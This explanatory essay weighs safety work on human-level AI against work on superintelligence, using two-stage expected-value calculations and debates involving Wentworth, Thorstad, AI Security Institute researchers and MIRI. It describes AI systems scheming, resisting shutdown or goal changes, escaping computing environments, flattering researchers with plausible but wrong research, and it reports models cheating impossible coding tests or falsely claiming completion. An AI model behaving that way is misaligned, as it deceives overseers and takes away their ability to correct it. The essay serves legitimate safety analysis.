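# Human-Level AI or Superintelligence: Which Safety Problem Is Worth More to Solve

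## What is being compared

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and researchers disagree about which ones to prepare for. Some focus on AI about as capable as top human experts, because they expect it to arrive first, while others focus on AI far more capable than any human, because they expect the gravest danger there. Researchers and money are limited, so it matters which aim has the higher expected value.

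The harm at issue is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. *Big Picture AI Safety* (Euan McLean, 2024), an interview study of 17 safety experts published by the research organisation FAR AI, found that most of them had in mind the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe does not require extinction or a single dramatic event. Some of the experts described AI systems taking over, and others described permanent damage to society. The near-term problem in this comparison is the safety of the first human-level systems. The comparison excludes present harms such as bias or job loss, although people often call those "near-term" too.

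### Two levels of ability

Human-level AI is AI that does roughly all cognitive work, including safety research, about as well as top human experts, but faster and in many copies. McLean gave his interviewees a more concrete definition: a system that can do about 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks for less than a human would cost. A system that matched people but cost ten times their wages would not qualify. The definition also doesn't specify which human the system has to match, which matters for safety research because a few very good people may do much of the important work. Interviewees often told McLean they preferred another definition.

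Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Joe Carlsmith uses nearly the same definition in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He excludes tasks such as tic-tac-toe, at which nobody can be vastly better than a competent person. He distinguishes a "minimal superintelligence", which barely meets the definition, from the most powerful agents that any technology could produce. The difference in capability may be enormous, and a safety method that works for a minimal superintelligence may not work for more capable systems.

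In practice, no clean line divides human-level AI from superintelligence, because abilities grow at different rates. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, was far beyond any human at Go and useless for almost everything else. Ryan Greenblatt, one of McLean's interviewees, put about a 40% chance on the first AIs to automate most human labour seeming much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Richard Ngo, another interviewee, focused on the length of tasks, noting that the models of the time could solve a five-minute puzzle but could not write a textbook. He extrapolated that a system would publish papers in theoretical physics before any could run on its own for a month. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, credits its newest model with solving two open problems in the physics of black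 holes. This is the company's own claim, but it roughly fits Ngo's picture. If he is right, the first system to reach human level on its weakest abilities will be well past it on most others. Carlsmith likewise expects AIs short of superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in some key domains, and so to raise some of superintelligence's problems early.

Speed and numbers further blur the line between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose a system matched a top expert in every field but was better than the experts in none. Its developer could run thousands of copies, each working faster than a person and without rest, and no human team could keep up. A small version of this already exists. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had more than 1,000 AI agents build a prototype operating system in eight days. It also had 1,000 agents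 spend 30 hours turning an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Such a workforce may not be a superintelligence, because extra copies multiply the work that a given level of talent can do, and on some problems that is not the same as more talent. Carlsmith considers a similar question about companies and countries, which also outperform individuals at many tasks, and borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If Microsoft or all of Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have played little better than its best single player. On other problems, the difference between more copies and more talent may hardly matter. Carlsmith suggests that if slow physical experiments hold up a cure for cancer, fast AI slightly better than humans might finish nearly as soon as a superintelligence.

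Daniel Filan raised a different doubt with McLean, arguing that a company with an unlimited supply of graduates would soon run out of people to supervise them. This objection weakens once the copies are as good as top experts, since they could supervise one another, but then somebody has to know whether their supervision is trustworthy.

By these definitions, AI in late 2026 is still short of human level. The best outside evidence on how fast it is closing the gap comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 or 3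 times as fast also plausible. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, so either they overestimated or other parts of the work limited the overall speed-up. AI's abilities also remain uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that runs from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering. This evidence doesn't show when the first human-level systems will arrive, but it makes them a problem for people now working in the field.

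### What it means to solve the problem

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check its work. An AI is scheming when it deceives its overseers to gain power or escape correction.

Carlsmith defines a solution by two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against their designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet and leave humans sidelined or dead. His examples of such "rogue" behaviour include resisting shutdown, misrepresenting one's own motives or abilities, and escaping from a computing environment. The AIs could end up with all the power even if they fight and trade among themselves. Benefits means access to the main good things that superintelligence could do, whether or not anyone then chooses to do them. The two goals are in tension because building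 powerful agents to get the benefits creates the danger.

Carlsmith says a civilisation has solved the alignment problem if it achieves both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities safely. He uses different terms for other ways of escaping disaster. A civilisation has *avoided* the problem if it never builds such agents, and has *handled* it if it builds them but can use them safely only for, say, mathematical research.

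This target is more modest than it may sound, because Carlsmith does not require what he calls "safety at all scales", the ability to continue safely to the most powerful agents that technology allows. He argues that people today should not try to foresee every difficulty in getting that far, and that their best bet is to get help from the first safe superintelligences. He explains in a footnote that "help" means the AIs would probably do effectively all the work. If those AIs report that they can find no safe way to go further, he says, humans would not have found one either. The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it leaves much less to solve in advance. It depends on the help being honest and competent, which his definition of a solution already includes.

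He also leaves out lasting safety. A developer could solve the problem and still be too late if a rogue AI is already loose or less careful rivals hold more power. Solving superintelligence alignment therefore removes only part of the risk from superintelligence, and any estimate of its value has to allow for that.

Carlsmith's scheme needs only a small change to cover human-level AI. The benefits of superintelligence he cares most about are "transition benefits": help with making the next generation of AI safe, with immediate existential risks, with governance, and with wise decisions about what to do next. He grants that there is a case for an earlier milestone, safe access to such help from AIs closer to human level. Solving safety at human level can mean reaching that milestone, so that the systems do not themselves cause a catastrophe and people can rely on the systems' safety research.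 The research can fail even if no AI is scheming, because an AI may produce plausible but wrong work, often called "slop", that passes inspection and later proves wrong. Carlsmith still aims his series at superintelligence, partly because he thinks looking ahead may be useful.

A handoff is the extreme form of this reliance, in which people let AIs do nearly all further safety research and strategy, including aligning the AIs' own successors. It is the most direct way that solving safety for human-level AI could also solve it for superintelligence. Carlsmith uses the word more broadly, to mean humans giving up their role as agents in the world, and he does not count that as part of a solution. He hopes for a future in which people still try to understand and shape their situation, with AIs as very capable assistants.

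### Total value and marginal value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 1,000 deaths has an expected value of 100 deaths prevented. For safety work, the natural unit is the reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. Stage-one risk is the probability that human-level AI itself causes the catastrophe. Stage-two risk is the probability that superintelligence does, given that the world survived stage one. The future keeps its value only if the world survives both stages, so the two risks cannot simply be compared side by side.

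Expected value has a known weakness when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous stake. *Does the following seem like a reasonable brief summary*, a forum post by Englander that lists the main disagreements about AI risk, includes the question of where to stop worrying about finite versions of Pascal's Wager. The wager is the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how one lives. This weakness mostly affects how much to spend on AI risk overall. It matters less when choosing between two lines of work that protect the same future, because doubt about the size of the stake affects both about equally, unless one of the risks is far smaller than the other.

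In practice, no funder can buy a complete solution to either problem. A funder can pay for some more work, and a researcher can contribute one career. The total value of a problem is the value of solving it completely, while the marginal value is the value of adding one more researcher or dollar. The problem with the higher total value can have the lower marginal value.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a full solution to problem A would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a full solution to problem B would cut it by 5. Solving A is then worth four times as much as solving B. But suppose also that a hundred extra researchers would get 4% of the way to solving B and only 0.5% of the way to solving A, because they cannot yet test their ideas about A on the systems in question. If partial progress brings a proportional share of the benefit, they would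 reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points by working on B and by 0.1 by working on A. B is therefore the better choice for them, even though A is the bigger problem. Different guesses about progress could reverse this result.

The assumption of proportional benefit may also be wrong. Half of a method for aligning a superintelligence might be worth nothing, in which case extra work is valuable only for the chance that it completes the method. And if other people or later AIs would have done the same work in time anyway, the extra researchers add little beyond finishing it sooner. The choice of priorities depends on marginal value, but total value still matters because it limits how much the work could achieve.

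### Two questions from an early exchange

Englander thought people familiar with the arguments broadly agreed that someone will probably build superintelligence one day, that there is at least a decent chance it will not be aligned by default, and that an unaligned one could well be extremely dangerous. One of the open disagreements he listed was whether AI that is less than superhuman poses similarly extreme risks. He also asked how much less capable a similarly dangerous AI could be, how far ahead people would see the danger coming, and how easy the problem would be to solve.

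In the discussion that followed, participants also asked whether work on those earlier risks improves the prospects with superintelligence, and up to what point, or whether it could make them worse. The two answers depend on each other. Work on human-level AI is valuable mainly for what it contributes to the later problem if human-level AI poses little extreme risk of its own, but if that risk is large, the work has value even when none of it carries over.

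## A two-stage calculation of expected value

Write r1 for stage-one risk and r2 for stage-two risk. Because a good future requires surviving both stages, its probability is

(1 − r1)(1 − r2).

With r1 = 10% and r2 = 20%, 90 of every 100 worlds get through the first stage and 72 get through both. These figures and all the other inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured either risk, and the calculation is useful mainly for finding out which inputs the answer depends on most.

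Cutting r1 by one percentage point brings one more world in 100 to the second stage, where its chance of survival is (1 − r2), so the cut raises overall survival by (1 − r2) percentage points. Cutting r2 by one point helps only the worlds that survived the first stage, so it raises overall survival by (1 − r1) points. In the example, these gains are 0.8 and 0.9 points. An equal cut raises overall survival more at the stage with the larger risk, because the gain depends on how safe the other stage is.

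Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, solve the same problem for any number of independent risks. Their decision-maker divides a fixed budget among the risks, and each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount, which they call the risk's addressability. The best plan is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio of baseline survival to addressability. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

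People are bad at seeing this. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They correctly favoured the risks that money would reduce most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a reader that the effect is modest when every risk is below about 10%. If the chances of survival are 90% and 99%, a small improvement at the more dangerous stage raises the overall chance of survival by only 10% more than the same improvement at the other stage. Someone who puts both AI risks that low can just add up percentage points.

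### Numbers for Wentworth's argument

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses a two-stage picture to criticise AI control, which is research on preventing disaster even when an AI is scheming. Wentworth thinks 2–20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that early human-level AI schemes successfully. He expects most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, but he gives no figure for that later danger.

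One commenter assumed a 10% risk at the first stage (r1) and a 99% risk at the second (r2), and supposed that a billion dollars could either halve r1 through control research or lower r2 to 98% through alignment research. The baseline chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Control research raises it to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%, while alignment research raises it to 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%. The gains are 0.05 and 0.9 percentage points, so a billion dollars spent on alignment raises the chance of survival 18 times as much as the same amount spent on control.

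The commenter nevertheless concluded that both fields deserve billions, and that the model is no real case against control research. This is consistent with a ratio of 18 to 1, because a field can be worth funding even when another is a better use of the money. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a cut of 0.05 percentage points saves an expected four million of the roughly eight billion people now alive, at $250 each, before counting future generations. A society could reasonably pay for both fields at that price. A funder with only $1 billion still has to choose, and on these numbers alignment research is by far the better choice.

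### Equal effort at each stage

The commenter derived the two effects from one assumption, that a billion dollars multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor at either stage because the two fields are about equally neglected and tractable. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. At r1 = 10% they are 9 to 1, and doubling them lowers r1 to 5.3%. At r2 = 99% they are 1 to 99, and doubling them lowers r2 to about 98%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor always shifts their logarithm, the log-odds, by the same amount.

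Under the same assumption, stage-two work has a smaller advantage when r2 is 20%. Doubling the odds of survival at the first stage raises overall survival from 72% to 75.8%. Doubling them at the second stage, from 4:1 to 8:1, lowers r2 to 11.1% and raises overall survival from 72% to 80%, a gain about twice as large.

More generally, doubling the odds of surviving a stage with risk r multiplies the overall probability of survival by 2/(2 − r), whatever the risk at the other stage.

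| Risk at the stage | Relative rise in overall survival when its odds double |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 81.8% |
| 99% | 98.0% |

Equal shifts in log-odds therefore always favour the stage with the larger risk. For small shifts, the gain is proportional to that stage's risk, so a dollar of stage-one work matches a dollar of stage-two work only if it moves the log-odds r2/r1 times as far. This ratio is about ten when r2 is 99% and two when r2 is 20%. A twofold advantage in tractability seems plausible, because researchers will be able to test stage-one methods on real systems sooner.

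The assumption of equal effort also has implausible consequences. Starting from 99%, ten billion dollars would double the odds of success ten times and bring r2 down to about 9%. Few people who put r2 at 99% would accept that. They usually think the problem is very hard, which suggests that the first few billion dollars would barely change the odds. If a billion dollars reduced r2 by less than about 0.056 points, halving r1 would be the better purchase even in the commenter's pessimistic case. So a high r2 alone doesn't settle where the money should go.

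### Work that helps at both stages

So far each project has changed only one of the risks. Stage-one work might also lower r2, for example by letting us trust the safety research that human-level AIs produce. How much would it have to lower r2 to match the value of direct work on superintelligence?

In the commenter's case, stage-one work leaves r1 at 5%. To match the 1.8% overall survival from direct work, it must also raise the chance of surviving the second stage from 1% to about 1.9%. This means cutting r2 by about 0.9 points, which is 90% of the cut from direct work. If r2 starts at 20%, the chance of surviving the second stage must rise from 80% to 84.4%, so stage-one work must cut r2 by 4.4 points, or 50% of the 8.9-point cut from direct work.

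So when r2 is very high, the case for stage-one work depends almost entirely on transfer. The required share falls as the two risks get closer and reaches zero when they are equal. Transfer can also go from stage two to stage one. If direct work on superintelligence also took one point off r1, the 50% in the second case would rise to about 61%.

The 90% requirement is relative to what people can achieve by working on superintelligence directly, which might be very little, so it may be less demanding than it looks. Someone who expects human-level AIs to do most of the work of aligning their successors could believe that stage-one work will cut r2 by more than direct work would. Whether transfer is that strong is an empirical question.

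### Uncertainty about the second stage

Most people who have thought about r2 are unsure of it. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a hard world, in which r2 is 99%, and an easy world, in which it is 20%, with r1 at 10% in both. Doubling the odds of surviving stage one adds about 0.05 percentage points to the overall chance of survival in the hard world and 3.8 points in the easy one. Almost 99% of the expected value of stage-one work therefore comes from the world where superintelligence is easy to make safe. Even for someone 90% confident of the hard world, about 90% of the value would come from the easy one.

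The same doubling at stage two adds 0.9 points in the hard world and 8 in the easy one, so most of the value of stage-two work also lies in the easy world. On average, stage-two work adds 4.4 points and stage-one work adds 1.9. That ratio, a little over two to one, is close to the ratio in the easy world alone, because the much larger advantage of stage-two work in the pessimistic case barely affects the average. Somebody who is unsure about r2 should therefore plan mostly for worlds with a fair chance of success, provided that effort improves the odds equally in both worlds.

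The gain has to be calculated in each world before averaging. Averaging the two values of r2 first gives 59.5%, and doubling the odds of survival from there would seem to add about 15 points. That is more than three times the correct figure, because doubling the odds adds most when the risk is middling, and neither world has such a risk.

### If superintelligence never follows

The formula has also taken for granted that somebody will build superintelligence. If p is the probability that it ever follows human-level AI, and a world without it is safe, the chance of a good future becomes

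(1 − r1)(1 − p·r2).

Reducing r1 by one point is now worth (1 − p·r2), and reducing r2 by one point is worth p(1 − r1). Lowering p raises the relative value of stage-one work, because more of the worlds that work saves go on to do well and stage-two work is more often unnecessary.

This can reverse the commenter's result. With r1 = 10%, r2 = 99% and p = 50%, the baseline is 45.45%. Halving r1 raises it to almost 48%, while lowering r2 to 98% raises it only to 45.9%, so stage-one work does more than five times as much good. The two projects break even when p is about 85%. If r2 is 20% and each project would double the odds of success at its stage, they break even when p is about 53%.

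The value of p depends only on whether superintelligence ever comes, so a delay of some decades doesn't lower it. A world without superintelligence may not be safe, because engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons would remain. If half of such worlds eventually failed for other reasons, halving r1 in the example would add 1.3 points rather than 2.5. That is still more than the 0.45 points from stage-two work.

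### Thorstad's argument that later risk devalues present safety

In the formula, a high r2 makes cuts to r1 nearly worthless. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this observation to challenge all work on existential risk. He argues that believing existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, although the two beliefs often go together.

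His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future after this century is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20% and nearly 1,000v at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk, and only this century's, by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f·r. Survival brings this century's value plus the expected value of what follows, which together equal v/r. Multiplying the two gives f·v, so the benefit doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

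Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further, because a one-point cut is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%. Thorstad tries other ways to strengthen the case in *High risk, low reward*. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, a 10% relative cut in a 20% risk is still worth only half the value of the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century at once is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

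The repair that can work is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but falls to a very low level if humanity survives a dangerous period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the same hypothesis as a case for giving existential risk priority. Thorstad shows that it needs a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, whereas the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

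Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Future technology will probably be more destructive than today's, and he finds no good account of how humanity would become wise enough to manage it. He also does not accept Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will buy more and more safety. Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, but pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A method for deflecting asteroids, for instance, could be used to direct one at the Earth.

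The most important reply to Thorstad on AI is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, a possibility he sets aside in a footnote. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to him, distinguishes risks that persist for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition. Superintelligence may kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive, the same danger need not return each century. Superintelligence may also prove impossible to build, and a benign one with a permanent lead over its rivals might suppress the other dangers. The post treats a 5–10% chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival as reasonable, an estimate its author described to a sceptical reader as a subjective judgement.

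Even a small chance that risk will fall changes Thorstad's numbers a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that risk falls to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and that it otherwise stays at 20% forever. The 10% cut is then worth about eight centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Thorstad has granted, in an online exchange, that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils yields astronomical value on many assumptions. The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that high risk makes safety work unimportant, though it leaves some people relying on small probabilities of enormous stakes.

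In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a related effect in an economic model of families who care about their descendants. Having children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so a higher extinction risk makes people less patient and less willing to invest in preventing it. For a family of constant size, the discount rate equals the yearly extinction risk. Like Thorstad's simplest model, this one has a constant risk, so it fits a permanent danger better than one that people might get past.

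Thorstad's argument has less bearing on the choice between the two stages. The two-stage formula assumes a time of perils with two dangerous periods, after which survivors of superintelligence are safe for good. If some other risk remains after the second stage, or arises between the two, it lowers the value of stage-one and stage-two work by the same proportion and does not change their ranking.

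### What the formula leaves out

The two risks may have a common cause. If AIs are hard to align in general, both r1 and r2 will be high, and stage-one work will mostly save worlds that then fail at stage two. In the earlier example of equally likely hard and easy worlds, suppose r1 is 18% in the hard world and 2% in the easy one, which still averages 10%. Halving r1 in both then adds about 0.45 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 2.0 when r1 was 10% in each. This may be the calculation's most serious omission, since many of the reasons to expect human-level AI to be dangerous also apply to superintelligence.

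The formula leaves out disasters from which the world recovers. An AI system could kill millions of people without ending humanity's prospects, and preventing that would be worth a great deal in itself. Such a disaster would also change r2, perhaps lowering it if it frightened governments into acting, or raising it if it left them weaker and more divided.

Finally, the formula treats every surviving future as equally good. Suppose that the probability of survival is 72% and that surviving futures achieve, on average, 50% of their potential value. Raising that average to 60% would add as much value as raising the probability of survival to 86.4%, a higher probability than either project achieved from the same starting point. Work on what people do with superintelligence once it is safe could therefore be as valuable as work at either stage. A project that makes survival likelier by handing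 power to a few people might also be worth much less than we would calculate from its effect on r1 or r2.

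## The case for putting superintelligence first

People can put superintelligence first and still think human-level AI is risky. Wentworth accepts a 2–20% chance that early systems will scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger AI.

On this view, the main danger from human-level AI is that it will fail to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Many researchers hope to hand that work to early AIs, which would then have to find the right answer as well as behave well. Wentworth objects that AI control research deals only with deliberate deception, and only in early systems. Stopping those systems from taking over gets the world to the next stage, but he thinks it does little to improve the chances of a good outcome there.

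### Plausible but wrong research

Wentworth extrapolates from how the large AI companies behave now to describe what he considers the median path to disaster. A company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI returns slop, but the team has little basis for judging the answer because it has spent its time on making current models behave. It can't test the answer on a real superintelligence either, since a failed test could kill everyone. The team decides that it has solved the problem, the company lets the AI improve itself, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

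He illustrates this with AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who had never seen one would find nothing obviously wrong with the pictures and could not tell real from fake unless somebody checked an actual chick. With superintelligence, the alignment method has to work before anyone can make that kind of check.

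In variants of the story, the team comes to believe the wrong answer in different ways. An AI that has learned to flatter its users may produce clever arguments that the researchers' favourite ideas will succeed. As a safeguard, a researcher may ask the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it works. But an argument that convinces these researchers is much easier to find than a real solution, so the AI will probably find a persuasive argument with a fatal gap first. Someone may also probe the AI's internals and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, without learning whether its research is any good.

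In other variants, the company is mainly at fault. It may never ask its alignment team to work on superintelligence, or it may want the team only for appearances. Even a company acting in good faith may be so large and hard to manage that it builds a simplified version of the team's solution, which then fails.

One reader doubted that an AI as good as a human alignment researcher would produce slop without noticing. Wentworth replied that being able to do good work doesn't guarantee doing it. A language model might write excellent research in response to one prompt, and in response to another predict what mediocre researchers would write, without considering what better ones would say. The AI would avoid the failures he lists only if it actively tried to, and he sees no reason why training would reward that.

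Another reader suggested testing AIs on problems whose answers people can check, and asked why anyone would distrust the alignment research of AIs that were elegantly solving old puzzles in physics and biology. Wentworth expects the same AIs to produce breakthroughs in those fields and slop in alignment. Training rewards correct answers when people can check them, but when they can't, it also rewards answers that appeal to the evaluators' biases. By this reasoning, Anthropic's claim that its newest model solved two problems in black-hole physics is weak evidence that the model could align its successor.

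A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay responding to Wentworth, asked whether slop is just a lack of ability. On this view, an AI that has the right answer but gives a flattering one is in effect a mediocre AI, and a more powerful one, if aligned, would help people make fewer mistakes. That would be reassuring if abilities improved evenly, but Wentworth's point about training gives a reason to expect them to improve last in fields where nobody can check the work, such as alignment.

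### Why the errors might survive review

The most detailed account of this failure is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). It assumes that the AIs doing the research are not scheming and examines what could still go wrong. The research has to end in what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. A convincing but wrong assessment is worse than failing to find a way to align that AI, because researchers who find no way at least know that they have failed.

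Such an assessment depends on judgements that are hard to check. Researchers can't observe what an AI would do with the power to cause serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and then judge how much these reveal. They must also combine many results whose errors may share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all three one time in 1,000. But if each test's pass rate is still 10% and there is a 5% chance that all three rest on a false assumption that lets any model pass, it passes all three about one time in 20.

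Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training favours work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the judges tend to miss. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one AI have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same errors. AIs may produce so much evidence that nobody can trace how the pieces depend on one another, and some of their arguments may be impossible for humans to understand.

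The paper also cites figures from the developers of two recent models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These models don't reliably admit failure. However, the researchers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how often errors escape notice when nobody knows the answer. These behaviors are also hard to describe as slop, if slop means innocent mistakes. Falsely claiming to have finished a task is closer to deception than making a subtle error in an argument, even if the model has no long-term plan.

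Human scientists also make plenty of bad judgements, and usually recover from them. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. The mistake did little harm while it lasted. In alignment research, a developer might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned AI.

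Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AIs to do hard-to-check research reliably, which is work on roughly human-level systems. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* finds Wentworth's account plausible and infers that alignment researchers and people working on AI capabilities share some interests. Slop is therefore a good reason to worry about more than scheming, but it is a reason to study superintelligence directly only if people can't recognise a good solution without already understanding the problem well. Wentworth seems to believe this, since the team in his story fails partly because it has only ever worked on near-term AI. If he is right, human research on superintelligence is valuable even if AIs eventually find the solution, because someone has to be able to recognise it.

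### A chain of generations

Wentworth grants that several generations of AI may come between the first human-level systems and superintelligence, but he thinks this makes the task more demanding. The last generation before superintelligence must solve the alignment problem, so the generation before that must get it to do so, and so on back to the people who build the first one. At each step, keeping the next AI from killing anyone is necessary but not enough.

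Bowkis and colleagues model the same process as a series of agents. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. If the next agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it. An error in assessing one agent can therefore affect the assessment of every later one.

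In an online debate about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one participant considered a chain of AIs in which each aligns its successor, and supposed that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. If the steps are independent, alignment survives ten of them 82% of the time and 35 of them slightly less than half the time. Defenders of the chain answer that the steps can be small, so that each AI has to align only a slightly better successor. But small steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. Twenty steps at 99% each are about as safe as ten at 98%. However, the calculation ignores the possibility that a later AI might find and repair an earlier mistake.

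In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem for superintelligence, and that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until somebody had solved it. Their claim about human-level AI is the weak point. A few systems at the level of a good researcher might fail, but thousands of them working quickly for the equivalent of many years could do far more than any existing research group.

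### The first critical attempt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, makes a more general argument for concentrating on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI developers normally make progress by trying something, watching it fail and trying again. Many problems in aligning a superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would first meet them in a system whose failure they could not correct. MIRI calls this the "first critical try". An AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to resist correction, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goals if somebody changed them.

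Yudkowsky had made the argument earlier in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. His book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divides AI development into a Before and an After. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can run as many experiments as they like, but only Before, and the results have to hold After.

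*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can't get round this by tricking an AI into believing it could seize power, because the trick works only on an AI weak enough to fall for it. Researchers would then need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and the first real test of that theory would be the superintelligence itself.

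They don't claim that success on the first attempt is impossible. Designers of space probes sometimes manage it, but with strong theories and robust tools that AI researchers lack. Even a good theory can fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics passed an enormous number of tests, yet anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were a few small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

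In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant agreed that the two regimes differ but denied that this makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The comparison is fair up to a point, because a change of conditions matters only if the thing being tested depends on what changed. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that previously could not have won now has a real chance of winning, which gives it a motive that was absent from every earlier test.

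An alignment researcher in the same discussion thought the story of Bob left out the intermediate stages. There will be many generations of Bobs, first as interns and junior staff, later perhaps as real mayors and governors. For the danger to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other tasks. The researcher thought this very unlikely and expected increasingly large failures long before a takeover was possible. People might still explain those failures away, but they would have missed many chances to act.

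Defenders of the argument answered that developers could fix every failure they saw and still not have tested how an AI behaves when a takeover could succeed. Earlier AIs may never have considered a takeover while they had no prospect of success, in which case there was no intention for developers to detect. This seems right, and it means that gradual progress does not remove the gap between Before and After. It does let researchers see which methods keep working as AIs improve and which break down, and that is evidence, though far from proof, of how the methods will work across the gap.

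The first-attempt argument therefore shows that success with weaker systems can't establish that a superintelligence is safe. MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene forcefully, but the argument doesn't by itself support that estimate. Lawfare's critical review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

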